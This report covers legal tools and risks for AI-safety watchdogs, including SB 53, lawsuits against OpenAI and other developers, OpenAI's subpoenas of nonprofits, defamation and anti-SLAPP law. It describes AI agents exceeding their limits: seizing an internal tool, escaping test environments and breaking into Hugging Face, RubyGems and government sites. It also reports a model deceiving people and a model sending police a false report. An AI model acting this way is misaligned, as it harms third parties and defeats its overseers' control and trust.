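Watchdogs can, however, measure the same thing at every release, such as how long after a model's release its developer publishes the model card. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 22 days after the model, and xAI's card for Grok 4 took 42 days. A published table of these gaps for every developer would come fairly close to the Gender Shades design, because anyone could verify the fault and watchdogs could retest every few months. The table could also show whether outside testers had finished before the company began using the model internally. A developer could improve its score by starting the safety work earlier or by releasing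 the model later, so the table might delay a release by a few days when a direct demand would not.

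## Can a warning lead to legal action against the company?

A developer's safety promise isn't normally a contract with the public, so for years a watchdog that caught a company breaking one could do little more than publish its evidence. California's SB 53 now lets the state penalise some broken promises. Nonprofits have also begun to bring their own lawsuits against developers, using older laws on hacking and unfair business practices. By August 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen had publicly accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of deploying AI agents without adequate safeguards, and in November it sued all three.

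### What SB 53 requires and who can enforce it

SB 53 applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, fall on large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The framework must explain the company's thresholds and safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

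A developer may still drop a promise from its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It breaks the law if it leaves a promise in the framework and doesn't keep it.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

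SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, that exemption might protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, since the company could say it had honestly misread an ambiguous clause. The exemption wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

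Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. If delaying a model costs its developer $20 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation equals the cost of a 72-minute delay. A company would probably worry more about a formal finding that it broke the law than about the fine.

A watchdog can send its evidence to the Attorney General, and any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is physically injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, which may be one reason California sued OpenAI under older laws.

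New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, so a watchdog's complaint should reach staff who already follow these companies. Illinois's SB 315 also covers frontier model safety and could let watchdogs take complaints to officials in a third state.

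A complaint in Europe could have larger consequences. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model and tell its developer to withdraw it from the market. The Commission decides whether to act, but a panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model, and a watchdog could try to convince the panel to do so.

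Officials can also use consumer-protection law to act on a false safety claim. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Four of the ten counts concern deceptive or unfair trade practices, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports. A watchdog can help with such a case by finding a specific claim that was false when the company made it, because a general statement that the company cares about safety is much harder to disprove.

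### LASST's case against OpenAI

LASST sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face without waiting for officials to act. It filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026 under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids accessing a computer system, or causing it to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data without permission and introducing a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

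The word "knowingly" is a serious problem for LASST, because OpenAI says it learned of the breach from Hugging Face. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges the agents themselves acted knowingly, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's best evidence may be OpenAI's conduct just before the attack. By LASST's account, OpenAI took an internal tool offline on 5 July because agents had seized control of it, then resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking.

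If that account is right, OpenAI had good reason to expect more trouble. But it may have known that its agents were escaping their test environment without knowing that they would break into another company. A judge would have to decide whether carrying on was wilful blindness or only carelessness, which may not be enough under this law.

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. When someone sues the developer or user of an AI system for harm, AB 316 bars the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't escape responsibility merely because no employee chose Hugging Face as a target. This helps LASST a good deal, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI had the knowledge the hacking law requires. OpenAI can also point out that AB 316 concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, is not the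 plaintiff.

Hugging Face would have been the obvious company to bring the lawsuit, because California's hacking law lets a computer's owner sue for its losses but gives advocacy groups no such right. According to California Political Review, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he decided somebody had to bring the case after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

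LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of another law, often one that gives private parties no right to sue, and LASST uses the hacking law this way. It also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair, arguing that the company makes unsafe decisions and leaves others to bear the harm. OpenAI and other technology leaders had recently urged organisations in a letter to make defence against cyberattacks an immediate priority, and Lotz thinks LASST's argument alludes to it.

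A nonprofit could try to base a similar claim on a breach of SB 53. Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under that law, but a nonprofit would be asking for a court order. OpenAI would presumably answer that legislators meant to leave all enforcement to the state. LASST avoided that argument by choosing the hacking law. That choice also lets it base its claim on a much more concrete event than a disputed line in a safety framework.

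### Did LASST lose money or property?

Standing is a plaintiff's right to bring a case. California once let almost anyone sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, but voters ended this in 2004 after complaints about abusive lawsuits. To have standing now, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges.

LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agents have hacked it. Its claimed loss is staff time, "dozens of hours of work" diverted from other projects to explain the attack to regulators, civil society and the public. It gave three briefings.

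The California Supreme Court's decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) supports this claim. A doctors' association had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that such costs can count as lost money if a group incurs them to protect an existing mission and they are separate from the cost of the lawsuit. LASST spent fewer hours, but the Unfair Competition Law sets no minimum loss.

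OpenAI could reply that explaining AI accidents is LASST's normal work. The doctors' association had to set aside other work to respond to a threat to its members, whereas the attack on Hugging Face gave LASST an important example of the danger it exists to address. OpenAI could also ask how many of the hours went into preparing the lawsuit, which LASST filed about ten weeks after the company disclosed its part in the attack. LASST may still win on standing, especially if its records show which projects it postponed.

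It would have had more difficulty establishing standing to sue in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about abortion medication, that a group can't obtain standing just by spending money to gather information and campaign against a defendant's conduct.

### What would an order against OpenAI do?

LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through AI agents, and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes such an order would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. LASST doesn't ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't allow.

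The first part of the order would mostly forbid what the law already forbids, but OpenAI could face penalties for contempt if it disobeyed. If agents escaped again, though, OpenAI could again say that it hadn't known what they would do. An order requiring specific precautions, such as staff who watch hacking tests as they run and can stop them, would be easier to enforce and more likely to prevent another attack.

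A court also needs a reason to think the conduct will happen again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST lists other break-ins, including a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software, and intrusions into Australian government websites. OpenAI can point to its new monitoring and stricter isolation of tests. But one of its models reached the internet on 20 September, after OpenAI had made the first of those repairs, so there is some reason to doubt the company's assurance that the problem is solved.

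OpenAI has said little publicly beyond calling the lawsuit meritless and pointing to the actions it has taken since the attack. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't say whether it disputes the facts, LASST's right to sue, or both.

The court does not appear to have ruled in LASST's suit by early December. California's suit, filed on 16 November, has made LASST's less important, because the state also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and doesn't have to show that it lost money. Even if a judge dismisses LASST's case over standing, a court can still decide in the state's case whether a developer is responsible for what its agents do.

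### The coalition's case against five developers

The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund went much further on 12 November, asking the same court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one each had that day. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a second request, to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

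The two lawsuits share lawyers, Whitmer and the firm Gerstein Harrow, and both rely on the Unfair Competition Law, AB 316 and a claim of diverted resources. They differ mainly in what the plaintiffs call unlawful. LASST accuses one company of a particular break-in, while the coalition objects to building more powerful AI in general.

Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs are suing on the grounds that the companies violate California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or property, such as pollution.

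Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who represents the coalition, says that the companies create a nuisance "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk". Such knowledge has mattered in earlier nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But lawyers for cities and counties brought that case over paint that was already on the walls, whereas the coalition is a private plaintiff that is mostly trying to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

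### Executives' warnings as evidence

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with statements by the companies' leaders to show that the companies know the danger. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and an executive who has publicly predicted a disaster can't easily argue in court that it was unforeseeable.

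The quotations differ a lot in quality. Altman made his remark about the end of the world in 2015, months before OpenAI existed, and may have been joking. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Dario Amodei's estimate is more useful, because he made it in 2025 while running a company that was building the technology. Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 is more useful still, because the company was describing its own business to investors when it wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. However, companies tend to list every danger they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

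Meta has admitted the least. The complaint quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", which is not an admission that Meta's products are unsafe. In August he criticised the idea that AI is so dangerous that power over it must be extremely concentrated. Meta can reasonably object if a judge uses Amodei's fears as evidence of what Meta knows.

The plaintiffs also rely on warnings from former staff. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* mentions David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who said the risks were "much larger" than those of a single nuclear power station melting down. Testimony from former staff could be valuable if it describes what managers knew and decided. A general warning adds less, because the executives have already said much the same.

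All of these statements are better evidence that the companies knew about a risk than of how large it is. Amodei's 25 percent chance that AI goes badly is a personal judgement about the whole technology. It doesn't show how much danger the next version of Claude would add, or how much a halt by five American companies would remove. To show actual harm, the coalition has to rely on incidents such as the false report that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. LASST has stronger evidence because its main sources, OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, describe things that have already happened.

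Using warnings in legal action against a company could discourage its executives from giving them. SB 53 partly limits that risk because a developer that believes its models could cause a catastrophe can't lawfully mislead the public about it, but executives can still say nothing.

### Would a court order a halt?

Standing is probably harder for the coalition than for LASST. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, from Boston 25 News, reports that the plaintiffs told the Associated Press they had diverted resources to deal with harms threatened by each company's models. They have to connect that diversion to unlawful conduct by each of the five companies, and a group that campaigns on AI generally may find it hard to attribute its work to a particular company. The complaint opens with four examples of attacks by AI agents, all involving OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so Google,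 Meta and SpaceX can dispute that their conduct caused the plaintiffs to divert any resources.

Even if the coalition establishes standing, a judge may consider a halt too large a decision for a court. OpenAI made this argument in 2025, after a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that the chatbot was safe. The company replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline. California judges can similarly decline an Unfair Competition Law case that would require them to set complex economic policy.

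An earlier attempt to freeze AI development in court also used Altman's 2015 remark. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported in 2023 that anonymous plaintiffs had asked a federal court to suspend commercial access to OpenAI's products, and development of them, until the company set up an independent council to approve their uses. They didn't get the freeze. The new coalition has better evidence, because a swarm of AI agents has since broken into another company. Its request is also broader, covering five developers.

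A halt would be difficult to define, let alone supervise. A new model may be better than the old one at mathematics and worse at hacking, so the court would need to define "more capable". Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, has said a pause must specify which work has to stop and how anyone would check. He thinks this requires government inspections and the power to stop prohibited work, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. A judge could appoint an expert to help but has no inspectors. The request about AI-led research is narrower, but engineers already use AI in so much of their work that the court would have to decide when a tool starts to "direct" research.

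A private plaintiff may be unable to afford an early order. California law normally requires a private plaintiff that wins a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues, to guarantee payment of the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. If a halt cost each of the five developers $20 million a day, thirty days would cost them $3 billion in total, which no nonprofit could guarantee. A judge has some freedom to set a smaller sum, but would know that the developers would bear the remaining losses if the order was a mistake.

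A complete halt therefore seems very unlikely. A narrower order requiring particular safeguards for hacking tests or for AI agents that do research is more plausible. The plaintiffs might also benefit without winning. If their case survives the companies' first attempt to dismiss it, they could demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and a company might improve its safeguards to make its record easier to defend.

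No court appears to have ruled on the coalition's claims by early December. When the plaintiffs filed, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Florida's September request for limits on OpenAI's development of new models was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times.

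## What legal risks do the organisations that warn run?

Each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents from the other and from people outside the case. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, the company used this power to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, LASST, the online petition group Ekō, the grant-maker San Francisco Foundation, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which opposed the restructuring.

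### What OpenAI demanded, and why

OpenAI sent separate subpoenas to Encode and to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's in August. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz reprints the nine requests made to Encode. Five concern dealings with Musk, and two of those also cover Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerns attempts to buy OpenAI.

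The other three go much further. OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates, and for everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and about SB 53, which was still before the California legislature.

The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, received similar demands without the question about SB 53. Johnston said that complying would have revealed to OpenAI which reporters, congressional offices and former employees he had talked to about the restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked LASST about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

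Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who isn't a party to the case, supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed the other groups because they had also campaigned against the restructuring, so Musk might be behind them. He called the subpoena to Encode routine and said that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers then negotiate to narrow them.

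OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who had led a $97.4 billion bid for the company in February 2025. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) called the bid fake and accused him of trying to disrupt its future. Court filings in August 2025 indicated that he had approached Zuckerberg about financing a takeover, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta made a bid (Fortune, 2026). Proof that Musk was secretly paying OpenAI's critics would have strengthened the company's claim that he was harassing it.

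But Encode is the only one of the seven clearly known to have taken part in the case. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, wrote that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed no briefs. Musk did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but the evidence linking him to CANI was much weaker. OpenAI was suspicious partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* explains that the owners, an elderly couple, had named the company after the street's old name.

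Encode replied that it had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Johnston said he would gladly have answered the same question about Musk if OpenAI had simply asked. He added that the Midas Project's tax filing showed it had raised less than $75,000 the year before, so Musk could not have given it much that year. Kwon had described the group as "suddenly newly formed", but Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that it was 19 months old.

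Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, gave a better reason for asking about money. She said the public should know whether the groups' backers own shares in OpenAI's competitors. That is a fair question for Encode, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended it for a grant from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. But the fund publishes its recommendations, and Page says Encode's brief included information about its funding. Wanting to know who funds Encode also doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a safety bill.

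The breadth of the requests shows that OpenAI overreached, but it doesn't prove that the company set out to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. But Kwon defended the requests in October instead of withdrawing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* notes that one of OpenAI's team leaders had objected publicly.

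### What the nonprofits handed over, and what it cost them

No court appears to have ordered any of the seven to produce documents. In August 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked further discovery into Musk's bid and Meta's part in it, ruling that it had to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes a judge as reconsidering an earlier decision to allow such questions after "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI wanted. The August ruling doesn't seem to have cancelled the nonprofits' subpoenas, and the Future of Life Institute received one on 2 October.

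Under federal rules, someone who is not a party to a lawsuit can object in writing to a subpoena for documents, and the party that sent it must then ask a judge to enforce it. Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon confirmed that Encode had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and said that discovery had closed. As of October 2025, Johnston had also not produced everything OpenAI asked for. It is unclear what the other groups gave OpenAI.

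The nonprofits' records did not affect the result. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and he said he would appeal, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The subpoenas were expensive even for groups that resisted successfully. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that legal bills would be large whether a group answered the requests or fought them. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay.

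Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance. He says every insurer turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Insurers might have hesitated anyway to cover a one-employee group that accuses very rich companies of misconduct. Without insurance, the Midas Project would have to pay the costs itself if a developer sued it.

The people who had talked to the nonprofits were also at risk. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and OpenAI's requests could have revealed who they were. A watchdog that promises a source secrecy should keep as few identifying records as it can, because a lawyer may one day ask for its emails. It needs to limit those records before a subpoena arrives, since destroying documents afterwards can be a serious offence.

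The subpoenas did not silence the recipients best known for criticising OpenAI. About six months later, Encode and the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, and LASST sued it the following September. If smaller groups decided to keep quiet, however, nobody would have a record of it.

### When is an accusation defamatory?

A group can receive a subpoena without having done anything wrong, but in a defamation suit the company accuses the group itself of wronging it. No frontier developer appears to have sued a watchdog for defamation so far, but careful critics take the possibility into account when they write.

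To win such a case in the United States, a company must generally show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about it, was at fault, and harmed its reputation. A private plaintiff usually has to prove only that the defendant was careless, but a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Lawyers call this "actual malice", although it does not require spite. The Supreme Court created the rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 and later extended it to public figures. A court would very probably treat OpenAI or Anthropic as a public figure in a dispute about AI safety.

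American law also protects opinions based on disclosed facts. If a critic states the facts accurately and then draws a harsh conclusion, readers can see how the critic reached it and disagree. The protection is weaker if the critic hints at damaging facts without revealing them.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires an internal committee to approve every release. A watchdog reads the system card for a new model, finds no mention of approval and decides to publish a warning. The committee had approved the release, but the company hadn't said so.

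If the watchdog writes "the company broke the law", it has made a false statement that readers would take as fact. The developer would still have to prove that the watchdog knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The developer could prove this fairly easily if it had sent the watchdog the committee's minutes before publication and the watchdog had ignored them.

The watchdog could instead write that the company "appears to have broken this clause", quote the clause and explain that the system card records no approval. The conclusion is still wrong, but the stated facts are true and readers can check them. Giving these reasons protects the watchdog much more than using the word "appears" does. Someone who writes that a company "appears to have bribed an inspector" without giving reasons is still suggesting that a bribe took place.

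A watchdog that says "the release was reckless" runs little legal risk in the United States, because nobody can prove that judgement true or false. The risk rises if the watchdog adds that people inside the company know how bad things were, because this implies that it knows facts it hasn't disclosed.

English law is less favourable to publishers. A company must first show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, but the publisher must then usually prove a defence. Under the Defamation Act 2013, it can show that the statement was substantially true, that the statement was an honest opinion and indicated its basis, or that the publisher reasonably believed publication was in the public interest.

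| Wording | Risk in the United States | Risk in England |
|---|---|---|
| "The company broke the law" | Moderate: the developer must prove that it was false and that the watchdog knew or seriously doubted it | High: the watchdog must prove that it was true or justify publishing it in the public interest |
| "It appears to have broken this clause, for these reasons" | Very low if the reasons are accurate | Fairly low, but the watchdog must be ready to prove the facts it relied on |
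| "The release was reckless" | Very low unless it implies hidden facts | Fairly low if the watchdog indicates its reasons, higher if it doesn't |

The Midas Project's February accusation against OpenAI was close to the second wording. *The MisAnthropic Statement* mixed a judgement about Anthropic with factual accusations, which are easier to challenge.

English courts can hear a case against a publisher based abroad only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment that doesn't meet American standards for protecting speech. The English rules therefore pose a much greater risk to groups with staff or money in Britain than to the Midas Project.

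A developer that sues a watchdog risks exposing its own records. If it claims that an accusation about its safety work was false, the watchdog's lawyers can ask for internal records to show that the accusation was true. Musk's case against OpenAI produced detailed information about Sam Altman's personal investments, a reporter told PBS after the verdict. A developer with weak safety records might prefer not to sue over an unfair blog post.

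### X's lawsuit and the laws against SLAPPs

A company that sues a critic can hurt it even if the company loses, because the critic has to pay lawyers until the case ends. Lawyers call such a suit a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP. California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant ask the court to strike out a claim early. If the defendant shows that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, the plaintiff must show that it has a realistic chance of winning. If it can't, the court strikes out the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

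The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate speech, used this law against Musk's company X. CCDH had reported that antisemitic and anti-Muslim posts increased after Musk bought the platform. X sued CCDH in July 2023, accusing it of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

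X sued CCDH, claiming that it had broken the platform's terms by scraping posts (collecting them automatically) and had used someone else's login to reach data held by an analytics company. X sought compensation for the advertising it had lost. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false.

In 2024, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd*. He struck out the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP law and rejected the federal hacking claim separately, because the anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply to federal claims. In a passage that YubaNet reproduces, he found that X had sued to punish the center for its criticism and had "carefully avoided" calling its reports defamatory. Advertisers had left X because of what the center published,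 and X could not use a contract claim to recover that loss without meeting the requirements of defamation law.

X appealed. On 30 September 2026 judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, seemed sceptical of its case. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that one judge questioned the damages X claimed and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Although CCDH won at the first opportunity, it was still in court more than three years after X sued.

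In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit weakened this protection in a different case by holding that a defendant who loses a California anti-SLAPP motion in federal court can no longer appeal immediately (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*). According to the law firm Haynes Boone, one reason was that judging these motions involves facts closely tied to the merits of the case. If a judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a weak case against a watchdog, the watchdog may now have to go through discovery and a trial before it can appeal. The court also left open whether California's anti-SLAPP law should apply in federal court.

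Most American states have some anti-SLAPP law, but there is no general federal one. A 2024 EU directive gave member states until 7 May 2026 to protect people against abusive lawsuits over public participation. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and can make the claimant pay costs and penalties. The directive covers civil cases with a cross-border element, which would normally include an American developer's suit against a European group. Its effect will depend on how each country has written it into law. The directive does not apply to Britain, whose own 2023 anti-SLAPP rules cover only speech about economic crime and so would rarely help someone who criticises a safety framework.

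These laws offer little protection against subpoenas like OpenAI's, because OpenAI made no legal claim against the nonprofits, so there was no claim for a court to dismiss.

### Sources who have signed agreements

Former employees often know things a watchdog can't find in a system card, but they may have promised not to reveal them. Confidentiality agreements protect a company's secrets, while non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, and can cover true criticism based entirely on public information.

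A company can therefore enforce such an agreement more easily than it can sue for defamation, because it has to prove only that the person made the promise and broke it. Sarah Wynn-Williams could owe $50,000 each time she breaches hers by criticising Meta. OpenAI's old clause instead put former employees' shares at risk.

These promises bind only the employee who made them, but a company may sue an outsider for persuading someone to break a contract. X tried a version of this claim against CCDH. The Supreme Court has protected people who publish truthful information of public concern that someone else obtained illegally, if they played no part in obtaining it. A watchdog is therefore much safer receiving a document than asking an employee to copy one.

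SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable managers, but it doesn't offer the same protection to someone who takes the evidence to a watchdog. A responsible watchdog would suggest that a potential source talk to a lawyer before sending any documents.

### Testing a model without permission

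Anyone with an account can test a released model, but developers' terms of service usually forbid users to bypass its safeguards. Testers often have to try to bypass them to find out whether they work.

The most likely penalty is losing the account, which could end a small group's research on that model. The developer could also sue for breach of contract, though it might struggle to show much loss. Breyer's reasoning in the X case suggests that it couldn't claim damages for customers it lost because a tester published accurate results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the American Civil Liberties Union also wanted him to rule that X's ban on scraping was void because it harmed the public interest, according to EFF. That ruling would have been more useful to people who test AI models, because defeating a claim for damages doesn't stop a company from closing an account.

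Computer-access laws carry heavier penalties. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal one, holding that a person entitled to use information on a computer does not commit the offence merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice may not count as security research. California's hacking law, which LASST is using against OpenAI, could also apply to a tester who breaks into a system without permission.

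In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. Several hundred people supported the idea in an open letter. The promise not to suspend testers matters at least as much as the promise not to sue them, because a developer can suspend a tester in seconds without going to court. However, a company could decide for itself who was acting in good faith. Longpre and his colleagues suggested letting independent bodies approve researchers or review suspensions, which would help a good deal.

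Evaluators who have a developer's permission avoid most of these problems, and watchdogs that only read public documents barely face them. The risk falls mainly on independent researchers who want to check a developer's claims themselves.

### Regulators and tax rules

A watchdog can usually accuse a company more safely in a complaint to the Attorney General than on its own website. California law strongly protects people who ask officials to investigate, though not those who knowingly make certain false reports. That protection may not cover a press release that repeats the accusation, so the release needs as much care as any other publication.

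Companies can also complain to officials. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's critics faced both complaints and subpoenas. Even a weak complaint can take up weeks of a small organisation's time, because staff have to collect records and reply.

A company can accuse a charity that criticises it of breaking tax law. American charities that can receive tax-deductible donations may not support or oppose candidates for office, and may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Criticising a developer for breaking its own framework normally counts as neither campaigning nor lobbying. But asking legislators to vote for a particular bill is lobbying, and a charity that uses the criticism to attack a candidate breaks the ban on campaigning.

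Many charities can choose a numerical limit on their lobbying, which is 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work each year and a smaller share of anything above that. A watchdog that spends $400,000 could use up to $80,000 for lobbying, including at most $20,000 for urging the public to contact legislators. It would owe a tax if it spent more, and could lose its charitable status if it went far over the limit for several years. Groups that want to lobby more can set up a separate organisation whose donors get no tax deduction, but they must keep the two organisations' accounts separate.

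## When does warning in public cost trust and access, and is private pressure better?

An evaluator that publicly accuses a developer risks losing the access it needs for much of its work, and lawyers can't remove that risk. Some people who worry about AI therefore prefer to press companies in private. Others think private criticism mostly protects the company.

### Two arguments about influence

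One argument for private pressure is that it helps critics gain access to a company. The most important faults may lie in internal systems, such as the monitoring of the company's agents, which outsiders can examine only with its permission. A company is unlikely to admit people who might embarrass it. Its engineers may also fix a fault more readily if they don't have to defend themselves in the press at the same time. If these claims are true, a group that wants safer models should seek access, criticise in detail and publish little.

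One argument for public warning is that executives who have knowingly accepted a risk learn nothing when a critic describes it to them in private. Staff, customers, investors and lawmakers might make those executives reconsider, but only if they hear about the risk and can check that it is real. An evaluator's silence can also mislead these groups, because they may assume it would have spoken up about anything serious.

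The need for access gives only some groups a reason to stay quiet. METR and Apollo Research depend on access for much of their work, but the Midas Project works from public documents and has no access to lose.

Apollo's testing of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is a good example of private pressure. Apollo found that an early version of the model deceived people at a high rate, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even inside the company. Anthropic said it had fixed the fault before the release. But the public learned of Apollo's advice only because Anthropic chose to publish it in the system card.

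### What METR agreed to

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers let it access and use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its other terms with developers have varied a lot, even within 2026.

| METR's work | What it could see | The company's rights over the text | What METR left out or couldn't see |
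|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Internal models, their reasoning and other non-public evidence | Approve the release of non-public evidence, without editorial control | Nothing else important to its conclusions, METR said, beyond gaps it noted |
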